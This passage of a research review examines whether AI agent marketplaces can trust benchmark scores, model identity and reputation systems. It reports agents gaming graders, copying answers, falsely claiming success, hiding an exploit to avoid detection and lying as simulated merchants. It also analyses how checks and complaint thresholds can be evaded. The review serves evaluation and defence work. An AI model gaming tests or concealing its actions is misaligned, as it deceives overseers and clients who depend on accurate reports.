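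BenchJack found 219 flaws in eight classes. The two classes that most often made a whole benchmark exploitable were shared environments, where the agent can interfere with its own grading, and graders that accept results the agent could have altered. Other benchmarks let the agent access the correct answers or had weak validators, which give credit for a few matching words. Most flaws affected either one task or every task, and the single-task flaws barely changed the total score.

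The researchers then had a second AI agent repair each benchmark and ran BenchJack again:

| Benchmark | Main flaw | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Exposed answers, weak text matching | No exploitable tasks found |
| OSWorld | Grader accepts results the agent can alter | No exploitable tasks found |
| SWE-bench Pro | Shared environment, alterable results | Under 10% of tasks exploitable |
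| AgentBench | Grader runs the agent's input as code | Under 10% of tasks exploitable |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader accepts results the agent can alter | Still widely exploitable |
| Terminal-Bench, SkillsBench | Shared environment | Still widely exploitable |
| FrontierSWE | Shared environment, alterable results | Still widely exploitable |
| MLE-Bench | Exposed answers, gaps in the scoring rules | Still widely exploitable |
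| NetArena | Grader runs the agent's input as code | Still widely exploitable |

The first repair stopped nearly all the original exploits, but on six benchmarks BenchJack found new ones that worked on at least half as many tasks as before. The four that fared better had sounder designs to begin with and went through three rounds of repair. If the agent and the grader run in the same process, a small patch can't separate them. A result of "no exploitable tasks found" means only that BenchJack found none, and a patient operator may still find some. The repairs protect a published score only if the tester used the repaired benchmark.

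### How often agents cheat unprompted

The Berkeley results show how much gaming a flawed benchmark permits, which can be far more than agents do on their own. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed the scoring in more than 30% of evaluation runs without being told to. The rate depended heavily on opportunity and, according to Buntz, reached 100% on some tasks where the model could see the scoring code.

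Those models are old now, but newer ones also cheat. IQuest-Coder-V1, a 2026 coding model, scored 81.4% on SWE-bench, but got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying known fixes from the project's history. If it had failed those tasks, its score would have been about 61%. Anthropic's risk report on its Mythos Preview model describes a case in which the model deleted an exploit after using it, to avoid detection. A marketplace that looks for cheating only in the files an agent leaves behind would have missed this, so the case matters even without a figure for how often it happens.

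A score can be wrong even without cheating. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified to measure its models after finding flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it audited.

The best evidence on how often agents cheated in 2026 comes from Sediqin and colleagues, who traced where agents' answers came from. They used 108 professional tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark and could assess 97 of them. Agents copied or made up answers they should have computed on between 10% of tasks (Claude Opus 5) and 51% (GPT-5.6 Sol). The researchers checked all 49 of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases by hand and confirmed every one. Among three newer agents the range was 6% to 43%, so newer models don't reliably cheat less.

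On the newest version of Terminal-Bench, the same method found gaming on only 5% to 12% of tasks, although BenchJack could exploit almost every task in the version it tested. The comparison is inexact because the method checks for copied or invented answers and would miss code written only to satisfy the tests. Still, it suggests most agents don't use most of the weaknesses they could exploit. An operator with money at stake could tell its agent to use them, so a marketplace should plan for the Berkeley figures rather than the lower ones.

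### Four checks on a recorded pass

Sediqin and colleagues didn't set out only to count cheating. They wanted to know how many recorded passes deserve belief, so they put each one through four checks:

1. They run the benchmark's own grader again on the saved output and see whether it still gives a pass.
2. They trace each answer value to a command the agent ran, a file it read or text it simply typed. A correct value with no computation behind it counts as gamed if the task required one.
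3. They compare the agent's final message with the result of the second grading, to catch claims of success on failed work.
4. They run the agent on the same task five times and see whether the results all stay in one band (pass, partial or fail).

AI judges help to label the evidence in the first three checks, by majority vote, but fixed rules decide the outcome. The researchers ran the repeats on 50 of the 108 tasks, on which the five agents had 84 recorded passes between them. A pass can fail several checks:

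| Agent's model | Recorded passes | Not confirmed by grader | Answer gamed or untraceable | False claim | Unstable | Cleared all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 18 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18 | 7 | 12 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 13 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 84 | 34 | 31 | 7 | 20 | 19 |

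The 22.6% of passes that cleared every check is a harsh figure, because passes that couldn't be checked counted as failures. Ten of the 84 passes came from tasks whose grader wouldn't run offline, and without them the share is 19 of 74, or 25.7%. But in 23 cases the grader did run again and no longer gave a pass, which is hard to excuse. The result depends little on AI judges' opinions of the answers, since regrading and repetition alone removed 50 of the 65 rejected passes.

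One of GPT-5.6 Sol's passes, on a task about genetic variants, shows why a single check isn't enough. The agent scored full marks and accurately reported success, and the grader confirmed the score. But the task's instructions happened to contain the answer, and the agent copied it instead of working it out. In five more attempts, it passed three times and failed twice.

Depending on the agent, between 18% and 46% of the 50 tasks had unstable results. In a larger set of 87 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time. An operator who can retake a test benefits from this instability, as a publisher can by resubmitting a rejected skill, so the marketplace has to count every attempt or run the repeats itself. Five runs instead of one would raise the median cost of the eight benchmarks mentioned earlier from roughly $800 to $4,000.

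Five runs per task still give only a rough measure of stability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unstable on 46% of the 50 tasks, but on 25% in a separate round of repeats covering the 87 tasks from which those 50 were drawn. The stability rule also checks only that the repeats agree with each other, so a run can pass even if they all contradict its score. One of the 19 passes that cleared every check was a Gemini run with full marks whose five repeats all scored zero.

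On Terminal-Bench, 76 of 180 recorded passes (42%) cleared all four checks, and instability was the main reason the others failed. A relying party therefore can't assume that one correction factor fits every benchmark.

None of these tests had an operator trying to beat the checks. The second check looks the easiest to beat, and a dishonest operator would do it by having the agent's own code write out the planted answers. When the researchers planted correct answers in runs that had looked clean, the check caught only 2 of the 45 written out this way, compared with 36 of the 38 that appeared without any source.

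The checks also provide little evidence about agents that recognise a test and behave better in it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 30 countries backed, concludes that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier, which makes testing before release less reliable. Good conduct in an obvious test is therefore weak evidence of good conduct at work. Mystery clients help only if the agent can't tell their jobs from paid work.

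### Detecting a cheaper model from its replies

An operator can pass every check honestly with an expensive model and then serve clients a cheaper one. The closest evidence on how often this happens comes from companies that sell access to models by name. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave replies that didn't statistically match those of the published model.

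Unofficial resellers look worse. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 of them, 15 run by individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves, and audited three popular ones. Of 24 model offerings, 11 failed an identity test and three more differed substantially from the official model. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google and about 37% through each of the three resellers. A failed identity test isn't proof of fraud, since settings and compression also change a model's replies, but clients lose out whatever the cause when accuracy drops this much.

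Some tests identify a model quickly when nobody is trying to hide it. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes LLMmap, which used eight questions to distinguish 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy. A cheat can defeat a fixed list of questions by sending those questions to the real model and other requests to a substitute. A cheat can also use the substitute for only some requests, which weakens tests that compare overall averages. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concluded that no software method worked reliably against a determined cheat.

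Partial substitution has since become easier to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test that needs only the text of 200 replies and a copy of the claimed model. For each reply, the auditor calculates how surprising the words are to the claimed model:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

Honest providers use different settings, which tend to shift the scores of all the replies in the same direction. The auditor corrects for this by adjusting only the temperature, which controls how random the replies are, until the scores centre on zero. The auditor then counts the replies with z above 3. There are too many of these when a substitute model wrote some of the replies, even if it wrote only one in ten.

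In 13 of 16 combinations of model, settings and substitute, the test caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time. It wrongly flagged honest services in at most 6.9% of audits. The 200 requests cost less than 16 cents, and the test also needed two to eight minutes on one graphics chip. Two older methods that the researchers adapted to the same conditions never caught 10% substitution.

When one provider's previous-generation Qwen model replaced the current one under ordinary user settings, the test didn't catch it at 10% substitution, even with 400 replies, and caught it only 7% of the time at 25%. An operator could look for a substitute that similar. But a similar model of the same size may save little money and perform nearly as well, so this cheat is less harmful than the one the test does catch.

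The larger obstacle for agent marketplaces is that the auditor needs the claimed model's weights (the numbers that define it), which developers of closed models don't publish. An agent's output may also combine text from several models and tools, whereas the researchers tested only direct replies.

### What secure hardware can attest

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner can't read or alter. The hardware also signs an attestation, a statement of exactly which software it loaded. A purchasing program could compare the software named in the attestation with the version the marketplace rated and refuse to pay if they differ. This would catch changes an operator makes to software on its own server, which OpenAI's plugin reviews and the Agent Name Service can miss.

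Confidential computing can now run with little loss of speed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. Well-configured systems lost about 1% to 3% of their speed, but standard software without the right adjustments lost 30% to 40%. The researchers work for Confidential.ai, though they note that NVIDIA also reports low single-digit losses. They measured only performance and assumed the protection was secure.

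That security depends on the hardware's generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that on NVIDIA's earlier H100 chips, the protection didn't cover the chip's own memory or the direct links between chips. The next generation encrypts both. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that NVIDIA still doesn't promise that its chips will resist sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip to probe its connections. An operator who owns the hardware could try such an attack, but one who rents a machine in a data centre would have little chance to. The relying party must also trust the manufacturer's signing keys and firmware.

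Attestation is useful only for the software it covers. If an agent's program runs on secure hardware but sends its questions to a model elsewhere, the program's attestation does not cover the model. An operator could then get a valid attestation for a program that can switch to a cheaper model at any time. The marketplace has to inspect the program for such switching before rating it, and the model needs its own attestation.

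### What cryptographic proofs can show

A cryptographic proof doesn't require trust in a chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's weights. With each reply, it supplies a proof that the committed model produced it, which a client can check without having the weights. Generating the proof takes a lot of computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for an older system, zkLLM, to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights.

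Newer systems handle much larger models. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced FlashProve in November, and the company released it as open source (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). FlashProve proves that replies came from Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights, without revealing the weights. Pogorelec puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times the ordinary computation. By default, each proof covers only one token, or piece of a word. A looser option covers every token in a reply, but a provider can still cut a reply short and pass it off as complete.

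The proof in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) covers the whole reply, including where it stops. Proving a reply takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing it and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, more than six times the typical one-cent agent payment. For the $400 invoice job, if each of the 2,000 invoices took 4,096 tokens, proving every reply would cost $128. But the client could wait for the results and then demand proofs for a random 100, for $6.40. An operator who had used a cheaper model on one invoice in ten would almost certainly get caught.

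Sable suits only models whose weights are already public, because its proofs reveal some information about the weights, and about 20,000 of them would be enough to expose a closed model. It also proves a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary arithmetic on graphics chips can give slightly different results each time. On a standard text, the whole-number version of a Qwen model chose the same next token as the original 86% of the time. The whole-number versions of two other Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two tests of knowledge and mathematics. A marketplace would have to rate the whole-number version, since that is the one the operator can prove.

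A provider can avoid the second restriction by proving only random samples of the ordinary computation. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) takes this approach, but under its default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation or replace just under half of the tokens and still pass every time. Lowering that limit to 10% would make proofs cost about 6.6 times as much. Song justifies the default by arguing that common ways of saving money, such as sending a whole request to a smaller model, corrupt far more than half of the computation. But an operator that knows the limit has a reason to cheat just below it.

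| Method | What it shows | Cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| API-TAIL | Replies look like the claimed model's | Under 16 cents per 200 requests, plus minutes of computing | Needs the weights, misses some close relatives |
| Secure hardware | Which software the machine loaded | 1–3% of speed if well configured | Physical attacks, models running elsewhere |
| Sable | The committed model produced the whole reply | 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens | Public weights only |
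| FlashProve-Next | Most of the computation was correct | Rises as the permitted share of errors falls | Allows up to half by default |

All of these methods concern identity. An agent with a valid proof for every reply can still be bad at checking invoices, and the proof doesn't cover what the agent's other software does with the model's answers.

### Votes and selective entries on leaderboards

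Public leaderboards face both problems, since people can rig the votes and developers can choose what to enter. On Chatbot Arena, the best known of them, a visitor asks a question, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) identified the model behind a reply with over 95% accuracy, even though the names are hidden, which is meant to stop people from voting for a favourite. In a simulation, about 1,000 votes cast this way were enough to change the rankings.

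In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) needed only hundreds of votes to raise a model's ranking. Their method also uses votes on pairs that don't include the favoured model, because every result affects the other models' scores. They tested it on about 1.7 million past votes. If votes were priced like bought app installs, 1,000 would cost $60. Both teams worked offline, so real defences might have blocked some of the votes. Chatbot Arena's developers worked with Huang and colleagues on countermeasures, including login requirements and tests to exclude bots. These make an attack more expensive, but people paid to vote could pass them.

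A developer can also raise its score without false votes, by entering many variants of a model and using the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. Suppose all 27 were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 10 points. The best score would then be about 20 points too high. LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, disputed parts of the study. It replied that developers who submitted fewer models were not treated unfairly, because any developer could submit more. That answers the complaint about access, but entering more variants would still inflate a developer's score even if every developer could do it.

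Llama 4 was also a case of substitution on the leaderboard. In April 2025, an experimental version tuned to please human voters reached second place, but Meta released a different version for download. LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made this clearer. The released version ranked 32nd when it joined the leaderboard.

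## Experiments with defences in simulated and replayed agent markets

The vote-rigging studies attacked an existing ranking. Five studies from 2026 instead built an artificial market or replayed the records of a real one, added a defence, and measured how much an attacker still gained. Their attackers varied widely in skill.

### Penalties that depend on complaints

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which language models act as merchants and write their own product listings. Each merchant sees its rivals' listings and some of its own product's true attributes, and can claim further attributes. Buyers prefer listings with more attractive attributes, so falsely calling a bag waterproof wins sales. The researchers told merchants to list only attributes their products really had, but under competitive pressure, 63% to 80% of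 the attributes the merchants added were false, depending on the model.

The merchants' other instructions conflicted with the instruction to be honest. One version of the prompt said a merchant's only objective was to beat its competitors. Another told it to ignore generic disclaimers, which a model could take to include the honesty instruction. The figures therefore show that an instruction to be honest doesn't reliably override one to win, but they don't measure how often merchants would lie under neutral instructions.

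The simulated marketplace can't check the claims and sees only complaints. The researchers' design, CARP, lowers a merchant's reputation after each round by

penalty = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

- D is the share of buyers who complained.
- τ is a tolerance. About 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, and the researchers set τ at 0.075 to leave some room above that. The penalty is zero unless D exceeds τ.
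- r is the merchant's current reputation, from 0 to 1, which the merchant sees as a rating of up to five stars.
- λ makes the penalty heavier for merchants with a good reputation. Buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely, so the same lie produces fewer complaints. With λ at 3.6, each complaint above the tolerance costs a five-star merchant 4.6 times as much as a merchant with no stars.
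- c sets the overall severity.

Take two merchants with 4.5 stars (r = 0.9), and set c to 1 for illustration. The honest one gets complaints from 5% of its buyers. That is below the tolerance, so it loses nothing. The lying one gets complaints from 17.5%, so its penalty is

1 × (1 + 3.6 × 0.9) × (0.175 − 0.075) = 4.24 × 0.1 = 0.424.

Its reputation falls from 0.9 to 0.476 (about 2.4 stars), not counting a small automatic recovery each round. Without the tolerance, the honest merchant would lose 0.212 per round for undeserved complaints.

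The researchers compared CARP with other rules in five-round markets of 30 merchants, built from real product catalogues. Honest merchants kept all their sales under CARP, 96% under three established rules, and 91% under a strong flat penalty. They kept 89% when the researchers removed CARP's tolerance. CARP also had the best overall result with all four models tested, counting both misled buyers and honest merchants' lost sales. Buyers benefit partly because merchants with low ratings sell less, even if none of them become honest.

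### What made the merchants more honest

A second experiment tested whether the penalty changed what merchants wrote. The penalty alone had little effect. The researchers then added a note, sent to a merchant only after its reputation had fallen. The note told the merchant that whatever it had changed in its last listing was hurting it and that it should reverse that change. In one version, the merchant kept getting a reminder for the rest of the run.

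With the note and reminders, the share of false claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. Without reminders, merchants began lying again once their reputations recovered. A neutral note sent at the same times had almost no effect, so the content of the note mattered.

Yang and colleagues describe the result as self-interested honesty, but the note came close to telling merchants what to do. No merchant received it without also facing the penalty, so the experiment can't separate the effect of lost sales from the effect of the instruction. The method also depends on the operator's cooperation. A marketplace could send the note to every penalised seller, but an operator who profits from false claims could filter it out before the agent reads it.

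### Gaming the tolerance

The researchers also told merchants that the marketplace ignores a small rate of complaints, and instructed them to stay just below that rate. The merchants exceeded it, and 47% to 77% of the claims they added were false. Their reputations collapsed, but they still misled 24% to 35% of buyers under CARP, and about the same share under two of the established rules.

A merchant that calculated perfectly could mislead 2.3% of buyers without any penalty. This figure depends on how many misled buyers complain. It rises to 8.8% if only 30% of them do. If only 10% did, a merchant could mislead half its buyers and stay at the tolerance:

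0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 5% = 7.5%.

The heavier penalty for trusted sellers wouldn't help, because it would multiply zero.

The researchers also assume the value of λ, since the marketplace can't see which buyers were misled. Auditors could estimate it by checking a random sample of sales, but the researchers leave this to future work.

No merchant in the experiment used fake buyers. Because D is a share, a merchant with 35 complaints from 200 buyers could get below the tolerance by adding 267 purchases from its own accounts. CARP would need a separate way to exclude those purchases.

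### Rating providers from past payments

Anduin gives fake purchases weight only when real money reaches a provider that the relying party already uses. Ramji and colleagues look for chains of three payments in which the relying party has paid provider P, another client has paid P, and that client has paid candidate T.

Suppose the relying party has paid P $4. Client B has paid P and T $8 each, and client C has paid them $1 each. Anduin has three rules for scoring T:

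- Maximum flow gives T a score of 4, because everything has to pass through the relying party's $4 link.
- The summation rule scores each client separately and adds the results. B contributes 4 and C contributes 1, for a total of 5.
- The amplified rule multiplies the $4 link by the number of clients who connect P to T, here two, and lets those clients share the capacity. T's score is 8.

Under the researchers' assumptions, the maximum-flow cut bound applies to all three, so an attacker's score can't exceed what its fake clients have spent with providers the relying party already uses.

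The researchers collected records of 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million in total, that agents and other software made over 157 days. They calculated ratings from 90 days of this history and checked whether each rating rule gave the top rank to the new provider that a buyer later paid. They then inserted a fake provider and calculated the least an attacker would have to spend to rank it first for all 813 buyers in the test, who had spent $41,331 in total.

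| Rule | Buyer's next provider ranked first | Cost of ranking a fake first | Share of buyers' spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | 526% |
| Similarity (number of shared clients) | 23.2% | $358 | 0.9% |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | 11% |
| Summation | 20.0% | $4,330 | 10% |
| Amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | 20% |

The amplified rule predicts about as well as the usual similarity rule and costs 23 times as much to attack. Maximum flow predicts poorly because many candidates hit the same limit, which left 78% of buyers with tied candidates. Ranking by number of customers looks secure only for the top place, since an attacker must match the most popular provider's number of customers to reach it but can get into the top ten for $848.

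The amplified rule's accuracy rose to 23.6% when the researchers used the logarithm of each client's total payments, and to 25.5% when they counted the days on which a client had paid. They didn't calculate attack costs for either version. The logarithmic version would probably be cheaper to attack, because logarithms shrink large payments much more than small ones. For example, 49 fake clients who spend 10 cents each, or $4.90 in total before fees, would weigh slightly more than one honest client who has spent $100.

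The 20% is also an average over all buyers. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and an attacker could rank first for that buyer alone by spending $291, or 2.3% of that amount. Under the similarity rule, the same attack costs $1.86.

The accuracy figures come from only 813 of the 136,646 buyers, those who within 30 days tried an established provider that was new to them. The figures measure how often the predictions matched the buyer's choice of provider, not whether that provider did good work.

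### If a provider the buyer already uses is corrupt

The attack costs depend on the assumption that the attacker controls no provider the relying party has already paid. That assumption may be easy to violate, because an operator can sell a cheap, honest service first and later use it to promote a dishonest one.

Suppose the relying party has spent $5 with such a provider. The operator creates 1,000 fake clients, and each pays $5 to the corrupt provider and $5 to T. The money returns to the operator, who can reuse it for the next fake. Under maximum flow, T's score can't exceed 5, because the fakes can't enlarge the relying party's own link. Under the summation and amplified rules, each fake adds 5, so T's score reaches 5,000. At the study's average fee of 1.7 cents, the 2,000 payments cost $34, plus the cost of moving the money back. Only maximum flow still protects against this attack,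 and it predicts poorly, unlike the other two rules.

A marketplace could limit the damage by capping how much of a score can come through any one known provider. Such a cap would also weaken honest recommendations for buyers who use only a few providers.

The proof also assumes that no honest client has ever paid the attacker's provider. An operator planning a bust-out can earn honest payments first, and the calculated cost then covers only the fake part of its score.

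Ramji and colleagues did this work at Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar that most of these payments use. Rating agents on public payment records gives them a reason to keep making publicly recorded payments, which would benefit Circle. In the paper's comparison of rating methods, only Anduin gets full marks in every category. The payments are public, so other researchers can repeat the calculations, and they should start by adding corrupt providers.

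### Limiting the money at risk

AgentValve, by Zhang and colleagues, limits how much a client can lose to the provider it picks, which even an accurate ranking doesn't do. Agents trust each other with fixed amounts of money, and a payment goes through only if chains of trust cover the full amount. If the purchasing program trusts agent B with $500 and B trusts T with $100, the program can pay T at most $100 through B.

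The system reserves that $100 of trust on both links until the client reports on the job. A good report frees the reserved trust and creates $100 of direct trust in T. A bad report destroys the reserved trust. If the client doesn't report by the deadline, the system frees the trust without adding any.

All the fake identities behind T have to share the same $100. In tests with up to 10,000 fakes, the amount at risk stayed constant under AgentValve but grew in proportion to the number of fakes under two simple policies. Because the researchers designed the simple policies to produce this growth, the tests mainly confirm that AgentValve's software enforces the limit they had proved.

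The limit caps the money at risk at any one moment, not total losses. If the program doesn't notice a fraud before the deadline, T can take another $100, so 12 unnoticed frauds would cost $1,200. A client who mistakenly reports success even raises the limit.

New providers can buy their first trust from designated parties that everyone must assume are honest. The non-refundable fee equals the trust granted, so a cheat who pays $400 and then steals $400 gains nothing. But an honest newcomer who wants a $400 job immediately would also have to pay $400.

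A newcomer can start smaller, because each successful job adds its price to the client's direct trust. If it buys $5 of trust and doubles the size of its jobs whenever the limit allows, it can take a $400 job from the same client after eight smaller jobs worth $400 in total. An operator planning a bust-out can do the same, keeping its profit on the eight jobs and then stealing $400.

The system also blocks much honest trade where few agents have dealt with each other before. The researchers built a trust network from transfers between owners of registered agents on Ethereum, treating every past transfer as a satisfied purchase. Of 100 sampled payments, between 13 and 50 went through, depending on how many links and paths the system allowed. For 44 of the 100, the network didn't contain enough trust at any setting. Nearly all payments went through on denser artificial networks with generous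 limits, so this problem may shrink if the market grows.

Approving a common payment costs roughly 4 to 21 cents, which is acceptable for a $400 job but not for a one-cent purchase. Dishonest buyers can also use false complaints to destroy trust between honest agents. When chains can have up to six links, each dollar a buyer has spent with honest providers lets it destroy at most $5 of this trust. The buyer may have received a useful service for that dollar.

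### One operator with many sellers

AgentValve can stop repeated fraud only if buyers notice and report it. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested whether language models can spot dishonest sellers. Twelve sellers offered used cars to 12 buyers over 50 rounds. One operator controlled three, six or nine of the sellers and always sold poor cars as better ones, using a different writing style for each identity.

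A seller's reputation was the share of positive votes among its last ten. When an identity's reputation fell below 0.3, the operator replaced it with a new identity that started at 0.8. With three fraudulent identities, the operator took less than 5% of sales revenue. With nine, it took 10% to 17%, depending on which model did the buying, even though it controlled 75% of the sellers. But buyers also became more cautious, and their bids fell from about ten per round to six.

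The study tested only this reputation rule, so it can't show which rules would stop such an operator. The operator also followed a fixed script that made it easy to spot. Its identities had average reputations of 0.4 to 0.5, while honest sellers had nearly perfect ones. If it had replaced each identity sooner, its scores would have stayed closer to 0.8. A lower starting score would make replacement less attractive, but Karten and colleagues didn't test one.

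They tested two ways to improve the buyers. The first was a prompt that told buyers to compare the price and reputation with the claimed quality. With six fraudulent identities, the prompt reduced the operator's share of revenue by about 30% without reducing trade much. The second was a small model trained with rewards for detecting fraud, making good purchases and keeping the market healthy. Its detection rate rose from 88% to 92%, even as the number of fraudulent identities grew from three to about seven.

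The four-point gain is modest, and the researchers measured it with the same script the model trained against. The model was also cautious, and its rate of buying from honest sellers fluctuated between 17% and 33%.

### Sellers who stake money on their claims

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) let the sellers choose their own strategies. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A good product cost $4 to make and sold for $8. A poor one cost $2 and sold for $3, or for $8 if the seller advertised it as good. A seller therefore made $6 per item by cheating, compared with $4 by selling a good product honestly. From a set round onward, sellers could also reset their identities to erase bad ratings, and they did so about 11 times per run.

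In half of the main comparison, sellers could attach a warrant, a deposit of $8 on the claim that a product was good. A buyer who received a poor product could pay $1 to challenge the claim and would win the deposit. If buyers challenge a share p of false claims, cheating on a warranted product earns 6 − 8p on average. Honesty pays better when p is above one quarter.

| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
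|---|---|---|
| Sales | 357 | 462 |
| Poor products sold as good | 46 (13%) | 14 (3%) |
| Sellers' profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' net benefit | $776 | $1,485 |

The comparison is weaker evidence for warrants than it looks, because ratings could not affect sellers' income. Buyers had so much money that they bought every product on offer in every round, whatever the seller's rating. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that ratings affect sellers' income only when buyers are scarce.

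Warrants were also voluntary, and a seller without one could cheat and still sell everything. The deposit therefore gave sellers no strict financial reason to become honest. The reduction may instead have come from the instructions in the warrant market, which described at length how false claims would be punished.

Further runs suggest that the amount of cheating depends heavily on such details. The researchers let sellers communicate and posted messages about rising fees, a price war or debts. With ratings alone, sellers passed off 7 to 10 poor products per run as good, compared with 46 in the main experiment. Warrants nearly eliminated cheating in two of the three scenarios but made little difference in the price war, where the average was 8 with warrants and 10 without.

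According to Lei and colleagues, warrants also reduced cheating in an earlier experiment by Mehta and others (2025), in which human buyers dealt with language-model sellers. Like other deposits, a warrant deters only the cheating that buyers notice.

### How hard the attackers tried

The five studies differ most in what the attacker was able to do:

| Study | Buyers | Attacker | Important attack left out |
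|---|---|---|---|
| CARP | Simulated, with complaints set by a formula | Models told to stay below the tolerance | Fake buyers and new identities |
| Anduin | Real payment records | The cheapest attack the researchers could calculate | Corrupt providers that the buyer already uses |
| AgentValve | Real transfers and artificial networks | Attacks that the researchers constructed, some of them worst cases | Repeated fraud that clients don't notice |
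| Agent Bazaar | Language models | A fixed script | Replacing identities before their scores fall |
| Warrants | Language models | Models free to change strategy and identity | Fake buyers |

Anduin's figures are the best guide to what a determined attacker would pay, because they come from a search for the cheapest attack and don't depend on a model's ability to find it. They hold only under the study's assumptions, which such an attacker would first try to get around.

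Failed attacks by language models are weaker evidence that a defence works. The simulated merchants that overshot CARP's tolerance ran on models from 2024 and 2025. A newer model might do better, and an operator could write a short program that tracks the complaint rate and adjusts the claims. These experiments are more convincing when the attack succeeds, since a real operator can do at least as well.

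None of the five studies tested automated checks, reputation scores and audits together, although each could supply what another lacks. For example, audits could measure how many misled clients complain, a number that CARP has to assume. Researchers could randomly assign similar simulated markets to the eight combinations of the three instruments. They could then give human attackers a budget and let them keep part of what they stole, so that the attackers had a reason to look for gaps between the instruments.
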